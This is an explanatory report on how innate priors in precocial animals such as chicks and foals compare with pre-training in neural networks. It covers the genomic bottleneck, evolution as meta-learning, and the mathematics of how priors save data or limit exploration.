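# Innate priors and pre-training: how evolved structure speeds learning in precocial animals, and when strong priors limit exploration in AI

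## Background: precocial animals, priors, pre-training and exploration

A domestic chick hatches wet and unable to stand or hold up its head. Four or five hours later it holds its head up well, pecks at objects and tries to preen its wings, and as soon as it can walk it follows anything that moves. *Instinct, with Original Observations on Young Animals* (Spalding, 1902; first published in 1873) describes these first hours from observations of more than fifty birds. The first pecks tend to fall a little short, as C. Lloyd Morgan noted in *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology*, and a chick without a hen to guide it pecks at food and non-food alike. By the third day it aims mostly at food, according to *A 'meta-analysis' of effects of post-hatch food and water deprivation*.

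Evolution gave the chick this head start by shaping its body and brain before it had any experience. Engineers give neural networks a different kind of head start, called pre-training. They first train a network on a very large, general dataset, then train it further on the task they care about, which it can now learn from far fewer examples. Many researchers compare the two. In both animals and machines, a head start also carries a risk, because a learner that begins with strong expectations may never try the best action and so never discover that it is the best.

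### Precocial and altricial young

Biologists call a species precocial when its young are fairly mature and mobile at birth or hatching and need little care. Altricial young cannot move around at first and depend on their parents for food and warmth. *Translating time*, a review of how development compares across species, lists ducks, zebras and seals as precocial, and owls, kangaroos, cats and dogs as altricial. Horses are also precocial. In *Neonatal Handling Affects Durably Bonding and Social Development*, undisturbed foals first stood between 16 and 111 minutes after birth and first suckled between 37 and 161 minutes. According to *The Apgar Score in Foals*, a healthy foal should stand within two hours and suckle within three.

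Species fall along a spectrum from precocial to altricial. At one extreme, young wildebeest and megapodes (ground-living birds that bury their eggs) are independent at once; at the other, songbirds and parrots hatch nearly naked with their eyes closed. One classification cited in *The importance of the altricial – precocial spectrum for social complexity in mammals and birds* counts 8,890 of 9,993 living bird species as altricial, so the chick, the subject of much of the research, is unusual among birds. Humans are harder to place because babies are born after a long gestation with working ears and mature organs, yet are helpless. Precocial young are not necessarily self-sufficient. *Influences of Maternal Care on Chicken Welfare* notes that chicks in natural conditions stay with the hen for five to twelve weeks.

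Precocial young are valuable to science because experimenters can test them before they have had the experience in question. If a six-month-old baby expects a hidden toy to still be there, it may have learned this from six months of watching toys. Testing the baby on its first day would show whether the expectation was already present, but newborns can do very little that is measurable, and no one may rear a child in the dark to control what it sees. Rodents are not an easy substitute, since rearing them in darkness keeps the visual cortex from maturing normally. Versace and Vallortigara (2015) make this case in *Origins of Knowledge* for using chicks and insects, which can act almost from the start.

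To test what chicks can do without visual experience, Spalding opened eggs as the chicks were breaking out and put small hoods over their heads before their eyes had opened. He removed the hoods after one to three days, when the birds were strong enough to act on what they saw, and watched their first minutes of sight. A modern version, described in *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition*, uses an incubator in a dark room and a chamber in which two facing walls are computer screens. The chick is moved from the incubator to the chamber in complete darkness, and the only objects it ever sees in the chamber are the ones on the screens. Chicks can also be used to study learning, because they learn some things very quickly. The best-known example is imprinting, by which a young bird comes to recognise and follow the object it first sees. *Assessing preferences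 for adult versus juvenile features in young animals* (Freeland, Emmerson and colleagues, 2024) describes imprinting as an evolved fast-learning mechanism.

The phrase "before experience" needs some care, because birds already have experiences inside the egg. Duck embryos hear their own calls, and this affects which calls they approach later. In the last days of incubation, chick embryos make rhythmic leg movements, alternating left and right. In *Precocious Locomotor Behavior Begins in the Egg*, Ryu and Bradley (2009) regard these movements as a step towards walking. A chick from a dark incubator has had no visual experience, but it has had plenty of other kinds, and whether those matter depends on the ability being tested.

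### Priors and inductive bias

Someone asked for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 will almost certainly say 10. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) uses this puzzle to show how little the data constrain the answer. The rule 2n, where n is the position in the sequence, gives 10 as the fifth number. The rule 2n + (4/3)(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4) also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8, because the added term is zero at the first four positions. At the fifth, the term equals 32, so the rule gives 42. Replacing 4/3 with another number can make the fifth number anything. Both rules fit the four given numbers perfectly, so the preference for 10 comes entirely from the person answering.

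That preference is an inductive bias, which is anything in a learner that makes it favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. The usage goes back to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who in 1980 defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from agreement with the training examples (quoted in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, 2025). In a neural network, almost any design decision can introduce such a bias. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (2018) lists the arrangement of the connections, the optimisation algorithm and even the order of the training examples as sources.

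A prior is what a learner expects, or is disposed to do, before it has evidence from the task. In statistics, a prior is a probability assigned to each hypothesis before the data come in, but here the word also covers dispositions to act, such as a chick's readiness to peck at small specks. A prior is innate if it comes from evolution rather than the animal's own experience. Every prior produces an inductive bias, but an inductive bias may lie in the learning rule rather than in anything the learner expects.

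Every learner needs some bias. Many rules fit the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, and a learner that treated them all alike could not predict the next number. But a bias is not always helpful. Among the rules that fit past cases, there is always at least one that gets every future case wrong, as *AI Biases as Asymmetries* also notes, and a learner biased towards that rule would do worse than one that made no predictions. Baxter (2011), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, describes the design problem in terms of the hypothesis space, the set of solutions a learner can consider. This space must be large enough to contain a solution to the problem and small enough for the learner to generalise reliably from a reasonable amount of data.

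A person might favour the straight line in the number puzzle in two ways. They might be unable to think of anything but straight lines, and so never arrive at the 42 rule, even after seeing the 42. Or they might merely prefer straight lines, and give them up when the fifth number turned out to be 42. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls the first a restriction bias and the second a soft inductive bias, and argues that learning systems should rely on the soft kind. Turney, in *Bias and the Quantification of Stability*, traces the distinction to work from 1986, where the two kinds were called exclusive and preferential bias. Turney also separates a bias's strength, meaning how far it narrows the options, from its correctness, meaning whether the right option survives the narrowing. A learner with little data does best with a strong, correct bias, but a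 strong bias that is incorrect keeps it from finding the right option.

### Pre-training, fine-tuning and learning from reward

A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. To train the network, a developer feeds it examples and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong, so nobody writes the resulting rules by hand.

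Pre-training fits a network's weights to a large, general body of data. For a language model, the data are mostly text, and the network is trained to predict the next fragment. It goes through billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more. Developers call the result a base model. Fine-tuning trains those weights further on a narrower task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a general model that developers train further on radiological images. Because the pre-trained weights already encode a great deal about the world, they act as a prior for the new task.

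The word "learning" causes confusion because fields define it differently. In neuroscience and psychology, it means a lasting change in behaviour that results from an individual's experience. In work on neural networks, as Zador points out, it means any process that extracts regularities from data and stores them in the weights. Pre-training is learning by the second definition, but a biologist would hesitate to say that a chick has "learned" abilities that evolved in its ancestors.

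A developer can fine-tune a network by showing it correct answers or by using reward, which is called reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, an agent (an animal, a robot or a program) observes its situation, acts, and receives a reward, a number that measures how well things went. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, which usually gives a probability for each available action. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward the agent can expect. For a language model, the actions are the fragments of text it writes, and pre-training supplies the initial policy. If the task is a mathematics problem, the reward can come from an automatic check of the final answer.

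An agent that learns from reward, unlike one that is shown the right answers, finds out only about the actions it takes. This difference matters a great deal for priors. It means the agent has to explore, which is trying actions that do not look best now in order to learn what they yield. The opposite is exploitation, which is taking the action that looks best on present knowledge. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) describes a trade-off between the two, because exploring gives up reward in the short run and failing to explore may lose more later.

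How much an agent explores depends on its policy. A greedy policy always takes the action with the highest estimated reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes two simple ways to add exploration. The first is to act greedily most of the time but pick an action at random in, say, a tenth of cases. With two actions, the agent then chooses the worse-looking one 5% of the time, however low its estimated reward. The second, Boltzmann exploration, makes an action's probability proportional to the exponential of its estimated reward divided by a "temperature" that the designer sets. At a temperature of 1, if the estimates are 1 and 9, the agent takes the worse-looking action about once in 3,000 choices. This is sensible if the estimates are right, but if they are wrong, the agent will take a long time to find out.

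Random exploration also works poorly when an agent has very many options. If a tenth of its choices are random and spread evenly over a million actions, exploration will pick any particular action once in ten million choices on average. The problem is worse when reward is sparse, meaning that nearly every action earns nothing. The agent then gets feedback only when it reaches the goal, so it can't tell beforehand whether it is getting closer.

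### Two questions and two kinds of harm

The comparison between chick and network raises two partly independent questions. The first is whether evolved structure does for an animal what pre-training does for a network. The second is when a strong prior keeps a learner from ever trying the right action. Evolution might be a poor match for pre-training and still give animals priors that limit exploration in much the same way.

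People often confuse two kinds of blind spot, slow unlearning and non-discovery. Newly hatched chicks peck at shiny objects without having learned to, which leads them to water in nature. Suppose a keeper puts water in a dull bowl and leaves a strip of dry foil beside it. One chick pecks at the bowl now and then and gets water each time, but still spends most of its pecks on the foil for another two days. This is slow unlearning, in which the learner finds the right answer but accepts it late because its prior outweighs the first pieces of evidence. Another chick never pecks at the bowl. This is non-discovery, in which the learner never collects the evidence against its prior, even though that evidence is available, here only a few centimetres away.

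Both chicks look equally thirsty. More time in the same pen will solve the problem for the chick that is slow to unlearn, but it may not help the other. That chick needs something to change what it tries, such as a hen that drinks from the bowl, a keeper who dips the chick's beak, or a burst of random pecking. To tell the two apart, an observer has to record whether each chick ever performed the right action, because a success-or-failure score at the end of the day doesn't include that.

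A learner whose restriction bias excludes the right answer will never find it. A soft bias is safer as long as the evidence arrives regardless of what the learner does, as the fifth number does in the puzzle. When the learner gathers its own evidence by acting, however, a soft bias can have the same effect as a hard one. A policy's support is the set of actions to which it gives more than zero probability, though in practice "more than zero" has to mean "more than negligible". For example, a chick that will make ten thousand pecks before it dies of thirst will almost certainly never take an action with a one-in-a-million chance, even though that action is formally available.

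### What each kind of evidence can contribute

Researchers can use conceptual arguments to establish whether evolution and pre-training are the same sort of process. These arguments often depend on the genomic bottleneck, the fact that a genome holds far less information than a full wiring diagram of the brain it builds. They cannot measure how much a head start helps a learner. Researchers can calculate that mathematically, and can also prove exactly when a learner will fail to find the best action, but these results apply only to learners that meet the assumptions of the proof, and no one has shown that a chick does.

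Experiments on newborn animals study real innate priors, but researchers have limited control over those priors. They can choose what a chick sees, but they cannot remove the influence of its evolutionary past. Fruit flies are a partial exception, since their generations are short enough for researchers to select for a disposition in the laboratory. In a computer simulation, a programmer can run evolution a hundred times, with and without learning, and change the strength of the inherited bias between runs. However, the simulated creatures are simple and live in a world the programmer designed.

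Artificial agents and language models allow the most controlled comparisons. Researchers can train two exact copies of a network, one from a pre-trained start and the other from scratch, and draw thousands of answers to see whether the right one ever appears, which is the direct test for non-discovery. But a language model's prior comes from human writing, and a game-playing agent's often comes from human games. Neither prior was inherited through a genome, so findings about them apply to foals and chicks only as far as the analogy holds.

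## The argument over whether evolution resembles pre-training

A developer who fine-tunes a network starts with a complete set of trained weights, whereas a foal's brain must first grow from a genome. Researchers disagree about whether the foal's brain, once grown, is in the same position as the pre-trained network. Some think it is. Others think that evolution provides the machinery for learning but leaves the weights unset, or that evolution is itself a process of learning how to learn. The same animals also come up in a related dispute over whether AI developers should give their systems a head start from human data at all.

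### Evolution as a trained starting point

The simplest argument for the comparison is that many animals have too little time to learn their behaviour from scratch. Zador cites a network that learned to answer questions about images from more than ten million labelled examples. To collect that many in a year, a child would have to ask a question every three seconds without stopping. Learning without labels could use far more of what the child sees, but many animals have much less time than a child. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Zador concludes that most animal behaviour comes from wiring present at birth rather than from a clever learning algorithm.

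Deer mice provide more direct evidence. Closely related species dig burrows that differ in length and complexity. When foster mothers of one species raise pups of another, the pups still dig burrows like those of their biological parents, so upbringing can't explain the difference.

Other things being equal, natural selection should favour abilities that are present at birth. Zador imagines two species, X and Y, whose adults are equally able to survive and reproduce. X has 98% of that ability at birth, while Y has 50% and needs a month of learning to reach the adult level. X would outcompete Y because more of its young survive the first month and its generations are shorter.

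This holds only if the two species end up equally capable. If the environment changes within a lifetime, a species that learns may become much more capable than one that doesn't, which may make up for the dangerous month. A fruit-eating animal, for example, could inherit a tendency to look for trees but would have to learn where the local groves are. The percentages in the two-species example are invented, so it explains why innate skills would spread but doesn't estimate how much any real animal inherits.

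*Priors in Animal and Artificial Intelligence* (Versace, Martinho-Truswell and colleagues, 2018) uses precocial species as evidence that suitable priors could help machines cope with unfamiliar tasks and surroundings as animals do. This is a weaker claim than that evolution is a kind of pre-training, since a prior can take the form of a reflex, a preference or a learning rule as well as trained weights.

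Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, makes the stronger comparison between evolution and pre-training in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025). He describes a zebra that runs about and follows its mother within a few dozen minutes of birth. If it began by acting at random, as an untrained reinforcement learning agent does, it would only twitch its muscles. Karpathy infers that the zebra's DNA encodes a powerful initial setting for the billions of parameters in its brain. AI developers can't rerun evolution, but they can train a network on the internet to get it to a point where learning from reward can work. He therefore calls pre-training "our crappy evolution".

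In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), Karpathy recalled an early OpenAI project to build agents that could operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. Without pre-training, such an agent presses keys and clicks at random, almost never earns a reward, and so doesn't learn. Developers now build these agents on top of a language model, and they are much more competent.

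This supports a limited version of the comparison, in which evolution and pre-training both get a learner to the point where its own actions bring useful feedback. Karpathy does not think the two processes are alike. Language models learn by imitating human documents, and he calls them "ghosts" to mark how different they are from animals. He also suspects that pre-training gives networks too much knowledge, that they rely on it even in situations unlike anything on the internet, and that they might do better with less.

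Patel objected that DNA cannot hold a setting for every synapse, the biological counterpart of a connection in a neural network. He suggested that evolution must have found something closer to a learning algorithm than to a set of weights. Karpathy agreed that "some dramatic compression" must be going on.

### How much wiring a genome can hold

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. One way to record its wiring is a table with a row and a column for every neuron, and a 1 or a 0 in each cell to show whether one neuron connects to the other. The table has 302 × 302 = 91,204 cells, or about 9 × 10⁴ bits. The worm's genome has about 100 million letters. Each is one of four, which takes two bits to record, so the genome holds about 2 × 10⁸ bits and could store the table about 2,000 times. Consistent with this, Zador notes that worms of the same inbred strain have largely the same wiring.

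A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with more than 1,000 synapses each, or about 10¹⁴ synapses in all. A table with a cell for every pair of neurons would be almost entirely zeros, so Zador calculates how many bits it would take to list only the connections that exist. Identifying one neuron among 10¹¹ takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits, so doing this for every synapse takes 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ letters and holds at most 6 × 10⁹ bits, less than a gigabyte, so the list is about 600,000 times too long to fit. Even the wiring of the cortex alone, the brain's folded outer layer, would need about 10¹⁵ bits. If the entire genome were used to encode the brain's wiring, it could supply only one bit for every 17,000 synapses.

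A baby therefore cannot inherit a full set of individually chosen connections, which is what a developer gets by copying a pre-trained network. A language model with 70 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up about 10¹² bits, nearly 200 times the capacity of the human genome.

But listing connections takes 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits only if they follow no pattern, and a genome can describe patterned wiring in far fewer. To wire a billion neurons into a grid, it needs only the rule that each neuron connects to its four nearest neighbours. Zador also gives the example of a rule to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, given the rules of the game. That rule fits in one sentence and specifies a very complicated network, but something still has to search for it. A genome has room for either the grid rule, which needs no learning, or the Go rule, which leaves almost everything to learning.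 So we can't work out from these numbers how much of an animal's ability comes from learning.

A genome also has room to specify every connection in a small circuit. If a reflex depends on 10,000 neurons with 100 connections each, it has a million connections in total. Identifying one neuron out of 10,000 takes about 13 bits, so listing all the connections takes about 13 million bits, or 0.2% of the human genome's capacity. Storage limits therefore don't rule out a foal inheriting a precise circuit for standing up.

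The shortage of space in the genome may even be useful. Zador suggests that this genomic bottleneck favours general wiring rules, which are more likely to work in new situations than a detailed record of old ones. The visual and auditory areas of the cortex, for instance, have quite similar wiring. Genomes could also have grown larger if that had been an advantage, since one species of lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of the human one. Shuvaev and colleagues used simulations, described in a later section, to test whether useful abilities survive this kind of compression.

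### Evolution as the designer of a learner

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, rejects the idea of "evolutionary pretraining". In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (last revised in 2026), he argues that more than 90% of the human brain by volume, including the cortex, cerebellum and striatum, starts out useless. Until these parts have learned something, their output helps the animal no more often than chance. The rest, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, works from birth and does little or no learning of this sort.

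On this account, a newborn zebra runs using finished circuits in its brainstem, while its cortex starts with the equivalent of random weights, so it is not fine-tuning a pre-trained network. The brainstem has its own circuits for processing sights and controlling movement. In mice, for example, a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird connects directly to another that makes the mouse run away.

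Byrnes accepts that the genome specifies the cortex's learning rules, its large-scale wiring, and settings such as how fast each region learns and at what age. Convolutional networks, which process images, show how much such built-in structure can matter. They are wired to detect the same small patterns in every part of an image, so they learn to recognise objects from far fewer examples than a network without that constraint. This wiring gives them a strong inductive bias, but it isn't pre-training, because their weights start out random and an untrained network recognises nothing.

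Inherited circuits can also guide learning. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can detect whether a song sounds right but doesn't specify how to sing one. The rest of the brain learns the song by trial and error, using the brainstem's signal as feedback. The bird ends up singing the song typical of its species, which most people would call innate even though the bird had to learn it. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, similarly proposes that evolution built many specific cost functions, or measures of error, each of which trains part of the cortex to learn what the animal needs.

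We therefore can't decide between the two accounts from innate behaviour alone. The fostered deer mice inherited something that determines how they burrow. This could be a finished program for digging or a sense of what a proper burrow is like, which guides their learning. Byrnes criticises Zador for treating the brain as a single whole, and the criticism has some merit, because the same behaviour could come from a trained cortex or from a fixed circuit elsewhere.

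The evidence that the cortex learns from scratch is suggestive but indirect. Different regions of the cortex handle vision, movement and language, yet Byrnes regards them as variations on one design, which would make sense if they all run similar learning algorithms on different inputs. The human cerebellum contains about 50 billion granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals in many combinations. A genome of less than a gigabyte could hardly specify the inputs of each one, and in fruit flies, genetically identical individuals differ in the wiring of comparable cells. If the mixing is partly random, the neurons that receive the mixed signals can use them only by learning.

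Studies of newborns are hard to interpret, even though they should be the best test. Researchers have argued for decades over whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out their tongue, since flashing lights and bursts of music also prompt babies to do it. Even a real ability in a three-month-old may be learned, since the baby has already been awake for about four million seconds. If an ability were shown to be both real and unlearned, someone would still have to show which part of the brain produces it. Byrnes says his confidence comes mostly from how well the hypothesis has helped him explain other facts about the brain. That is a reason to take it seriously, but it won't persuade someone who finds those explanations less convincing.

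However, some wiring that looks inherited may be learned before the eyes open. In animals that have never seen anything, some cells in the visual cortex already respond to lines at particular angles. But waves of spontaneous activity sweep across the retina before the eyes open, and blocking these waves badly disrupts the development of the visual cortex. The cortex may therefore be learning from signals that the eye produces by itself. If so, "pre-training" describes this stage of development fairly literally, except that evolution has supplied the training data rather than the weights. It is also unclear when to say a brain has started learning, because neurons are already active while they are still moving into place and forming connections.

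### Evolution as meta-learning

Meta-learning means training a learner's starting point or learning rule so that it learns new tasks faster. In the inner loop, the learner works on one task, and in the outer loop, an algorithm adjusts how the next learner begins or learns. Zador describes evolution in these terms, with lifetimes as the inner loop, generations as the outer loop, and number of offspring as the reward. In *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground* (2026), Grimmer goes further and derives a standard form of meta-learning from mutation, selection and the risk of dying young.

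The derivation begins with a population of asexual organisms. Each has a genotype φ, a list of numbers, and a fitness F(φ), which reflects its chance of surviving and how many offspring it leaves. Selection multiplies each genotype's share of the population by its fitness. Mutation then adds a small random change, with variance μ², to each number in every child's genotype.

Consider a group whose genotypes form a narrow bell curve with mean m and variance σ². The logarithm of a bell curve is a parabola, −(φ − m)²/2σ² plus a constant. Over a narrow enough range, the logarithm of fitness is close to a straight line with some slope s. Multiplying the bell curve by fitness means adding the two logarithms, which gives

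−(φ − m)²/2σ² + s(φ − m)

plus a constant. This is another parabola, with its peak at φ = m + σ²s, so the surviving group is again a bell curve and selection has shifted its mean:

new mean = old mean + σ² × (slope of log-fitness)

This is a step of gradient ascent, the method of repeatedly moving in the direction that increases some quantity fastest. Developers train neural networks with the same kind of step. Here the group's variance sets the size of the step, so a group of identical members does not move.

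Mutation adds μ² to the group's variance every generation, so the group would eventually become too wide for the straight-line approximation. To avoid this, Grimmer follows a narrower subgroup, picked at random. The subgroup's mean may differ from the whole group's, which adds some noise to each step. The slope also changes between generations as the environment changes. The lineage therefore follows a noisy form of stochastic gradient ascent, in which each step uses the slope for that generation's sample of conditions. Following many such lineages and weighting each by its fitness recovers the evolution of the whole population.

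The next step is to work out what log-fitness measures. Grimmer imagines a species of bird in which each generation grows up among different predators. A young bird faces N attacks, one after another, and has to identify the predator each time. If it is right, it escapes. If it is wrong, it dies with probability ε. Birds that survive all N attacks get one chance to reproduce. Let fₙ be the probability of a mistake at attack n, counting from zero. If all survivors leave the same number of offspring on average, fitness is proportional to the chance of surviving childhood:

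F = (1 − εf₀)(1 − εf₁) … (1 − εf_N₋₁)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log F = log(1 − εf₀) + log(1 − εf₁) + … + log(1 − εf_N₋₁)

Each term measures how well the bird performs at one moment, so log-fitness adds up its performance over the whole learning period. MAML++, a meta-learning method designed to make training more stable, has the same objective. An earlier method, MAML, scores only the performance at the end. Grimmer compares MAML to a final exam and MAML++ to regular assignments.

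Zador's two species illustrate the difference. Suppose young animals face 100 attacks in their first month, and one mistake in fifty is fatal. Species X, which starts at 98% accuracy, makes about two mistakes, and 96% of its young survive. Species Y improves steadily from 50% to 98% and makes about 26 mistakes. Only about 59% of its young survive, although by the end of the month the survivors are as capable as those of species X. If animals can reproduce throughout the month and not just at the end, early mistakes do even more harm because they put more future offspring at risk.

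A bird's genotype affects this sum by setting the bird's initial weights and learning rule. Grimmer shows that the slope of log-fitness splits into one term for each. Selection can therefore improve the initial weights, for example by giving chicks a way to detect edges or tell a threat in the sky from one in the water. It can also improve the learning rule, perhaps by making some connections harder to change or by speeding up learning at certain ages. The same process can thus produce either Karpathy's zebra or Byrnes's untrained cortex, depending on the ability and the environment in which it evolved.

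The result holds only for populations that meet the model's assumptions, including asexual reproduction and mutations of equal size in every direction. The model also lets a genotype set the initial weights with unlimited precision. In a real animal, one gene affects many synapses at once, so selection can reach only starting points that compact wiring rules can produce.

Another assumption, more important for the danger of strong priors, is that the model's birds learn from the correct answer after each attack, whatever they guessed. Grimmer states this requirement explicitly. A bird may be slow to unlearn a misleading prior, but the prior can't keep it from seeing the evidence against it, so we can't use the derivation to judge whether evolved priors limit exploration.

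Grimmer also compares the amounts of data. An unbroken line of parents and children hearing 20,000 words a day for 100,000 years would have heard about 730 billion words. The language model GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, or fragments of text, and current models train on trillions. This similarity in scale is weaker evidence than it seems, because pre-training adjusts a network's weights directly in response to the text, whereas natural selection acts only on who survives and has children. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, calls evolution a bad analogy for AI training because the animals in one generation together take many billions of learning steps and then die. Humans can pass on some of what they learn by teaching, but not through their genes.

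### Sutton's case for learning from experience

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, objects to the comparison for a different reason. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that AI researchers keep building their own knowledge into their systems, which helps for a while, but that general methods that can use more computation, with search and learning as his main examples, eventually work better. He now argues that agents should learn from the results of their own actions rather than from records of what people did.

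In the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Patel suggested that imitating human text gives a model a good prior, because the model then gets some answers right and can learn from reward. Sutton disagreed. He said that a prior is an initial belief about what is true, and that a model that only copies what people say can't be right or wrong because it has no goal that would make one continuation better than another. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward, so an agent can test its initial beliefs.

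This is a reasonable objection to calling a base model's text predictions knowledge, but it is weaker once a developer adds a reward. There is then a right answer to a mathematics problem, for example, and pre-training affects how likely the model is to produce it. Pre-training therefore gives the model a prior, in the sense of a disposition to act.

Sutton also argued that, in practice, people who are attached to existing human knowledge end up neglecting learning, a worry that does not depend on the definition. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* (2026), he said that there is "nothing wrong with prior knowledge" and that prior knowledge and learning should complement each other. He regards language models as a success because training on the internet let developers use enormous amounts of computation, but also as a warning because the internet is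 finite and the weights of most models stop changing once people start using them. Supporters of this view often cite AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games and is discussed in a later section.

Sutton also appeals to animals, arguing that nobody can show a baby which muscles to move and that squirrels learn about the world without going to school. Karpathy accepts that animals don't learn from labelled examples but denies that this makes them blank slates, since much of what looks like learning may be the brain maturing, or fine-tuning of something already there. He also thinks Go is too simple and closed a world to show that learning from nothing would work elsewhere. Squirrels take months to start jumping between trees, which leaves plenty of time to learn, while a zebra runs within an hour of birth, so neither animal shows much about how the other acquires its skills.

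Grimmer also replies that evolved priors are not hand-coded. *The Bitter Lesson* warns against knowledge that people write into a system, but a zebra's instincts came from trial and error on a vast scale. With enough computation, researchers could evolve innate structure in a simulation. Ordinary training is arguably less faithful to the essay, since engineers design the algorithm that updates the weights. This is a good defence of evolved priors but a weaker defence of pre-training on human text, because that knowledge still comes from people and is in limited supply, even if nobody coded it by hand.

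Sutton also expects future machines to begin with much prior knowledge. In the Sequoia Capital interview, he predicted that people would copy an intelligent robot and let the copy keep learning, rather than train each robot from scratch. The copy would start with every weight the first robot had learned, whereas no animal can pass everything it has learned to its young.

### When selection should favour skills that are ready at birth

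Because the squirrel and the zebra differ, the question may be better asked about particular skills than about evolution in general. In *The Altricial-Precocial Spectrum for Robots* (2005), Sloman and Chappell proposed that every species has its own mixture of precocial and altricial skills, and listed conditions that should favour each kind.

| Condition | Kind of skill it favours | Example |
|---|---|---|
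| The young have little chance to learn the skill | Precocial | Young blackcaps, a kind of songbird, make their first migration alone |
| Failure is likely to kill | Precocial | Birds that nest on cliffs have to fly properly the first time |
| Learning would take too long | Precocial | Wildebeest calves have to keep up with the herd soon after birth |
| The environment is unpredictable | Altricial | Fleeing prey is hard to predict, while grass is not, so hunters have more to learn than grazers |
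| The species meets conditions it has never met before | Altricial | Opponents keep inventing new weapons |

The blackcap and the cliff-nesting birds hatch helpless, yet each needs at least one skill that works without practice. Altricial skills also have drawbacks. Learning takes time and can be dangerous, parents have to feed and guard their young, and brains use a lot of energy (about 20% of the total in a resting human). Grimmer's model includes two of the conditions in the table, since ε measures how deadly a failure is and the predators change unpredictably between generations. The items on the list are still conjectures, though the examples are well chosen. Testing them would require comparing the same skill across many species that differ in these conditions.

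Sloman and Chappell also warned early on that an animal can start with too much. An inherited skill may provide the wrong building blocks for a skill the animal needs later, and the nervous system may be hard to rewire. They called this over-commitment. Where the risk is serious, a species may do better to give up the ready-made skill and stay flexible, provided that parents look after the helpless young.

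Over-commitment resembles a restriction bias, because the animal may be unable to change even after receiving all the evidence it needs. Non-discovery, however, can occur in an animal that is able to change but never tries the right action.

Other inherited dispositions make an animal explore more. Sloman and Chappell suggest that the most sophisticated altricial learners inherit ways of generating varied actions and noticing interesting results, even when no reward follows. A young animal might separately learn to pick things up and to bring its hand to its mouth, then combine the two into a single action. Sloman and Chappell describe a small program, based on an idea of the computer scientist Oliver Selfridge, that combines actions in this way. Given a hard task at the start, the program searches through combinations of basic actions and stops without solving it. It can solve the task after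 practising on suitable easier ones and storing the combinations that work, because each step of its search can then use a stored combination instead of a single basic action.

### What the arguments leave to experiments

A foal that stands within two hours of birth fits all of these accounts, so researchers need cases where the accounts predict different things. If Byrnes is right that the cortex is useless at birth, disabling a newborn's cortex should hardly change its behaviour, but if the cortex arrives pre-trained, the loss should be obvious. Rearing animals without a particular kind of experience can show whether an ability depends on it, though not which part of the brain is responsible. The meta-learning account leaves open when selection improves the starting point and when it improves the learning rule. Grimmer proposes simulations to find out but ran none. This report later covers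 the best-known existing simulations, which concern the Baldwin effect (the influence of learning within a lifetime on the course of evolution).

None of the four views establishes how much experience an inherited prior saves an animal, or how often it keeps the animal from trying something better. A pre-trained cortex, a fixed reflex or an evolved learning rule could each do both.

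## The mathematics of how a prior saves data and how it can hide the right action

How much experience a prior saves depends on where the learner's evidence comes from. A bad prior requires surprisingly little extra experience when someone else supplies the examples, but an equally bad one can require thousands or millions of times as much when the learner has to find the evidence by acting. For idealised learners, both results follow from elementary probability.

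### Learning from examples that someone else supplies

Suppose a young bird has to learn which berries are safe, and a parent shows it examples of safe and poisonous berries. The bird starts with many possible rules for sorting every berry into "safe" or "poisonous", and gives each rule h a prior probability P(h). After m examples, it discards every rule that misclassifies any of them and adopts the remaining rule with the highest prior.

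The danger is that a bad rule survives by luck. Call a rule bad if it is wrong about more than a fraction ε of berries. It then gets m independent examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is no more than exp(−εm). The learner wants the total chance of being fooled to be at most δ, so it divides this allowance among the rules and gives rule h the share δP(h). The priors add up to 1, so the shares add up to δ. Requiring exp(−εm) ≤ δP(h) and taking logarithms gives

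m ≥ (ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ) / ε

This is the Occam bound. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) derives it in a more general form. The true rule always fits the examples, so the rule the learner adopts has a prior at least as high as the true rule's. We can therefore use the true rule's prior in the formula.

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the learner must be 95% sure that its rule is wrong about at most one berry in ten. If the true rule has a prior of 0.1, about 53 examples are enough. A prior of one in a million raises this to about 168, and one in a trillion to about 306. Each tenfold drop in the prior adds only about 23 examples, because the number needed grows with the logarithm of the prior's inverse.

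Langford also connects priors to description length. If a rule takes d bits to write down in a fixed language, the learner can give it a prior of 2⁻ᵈ. Each extra bit then requires about seven more examples.

If some examples are mislabelled, perhaps no rule fits them all. A related bound says that, with probability 1 − δ, every rule's true error is at most its error on the examples plus

√((ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ) / 2m)

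To bring this margin down to 0.1, the learner needs about 265, 841 or 1,531 examples for the same three priors. That is five times as many as before, but the number still grows only logarithmically as the prior gets worse.

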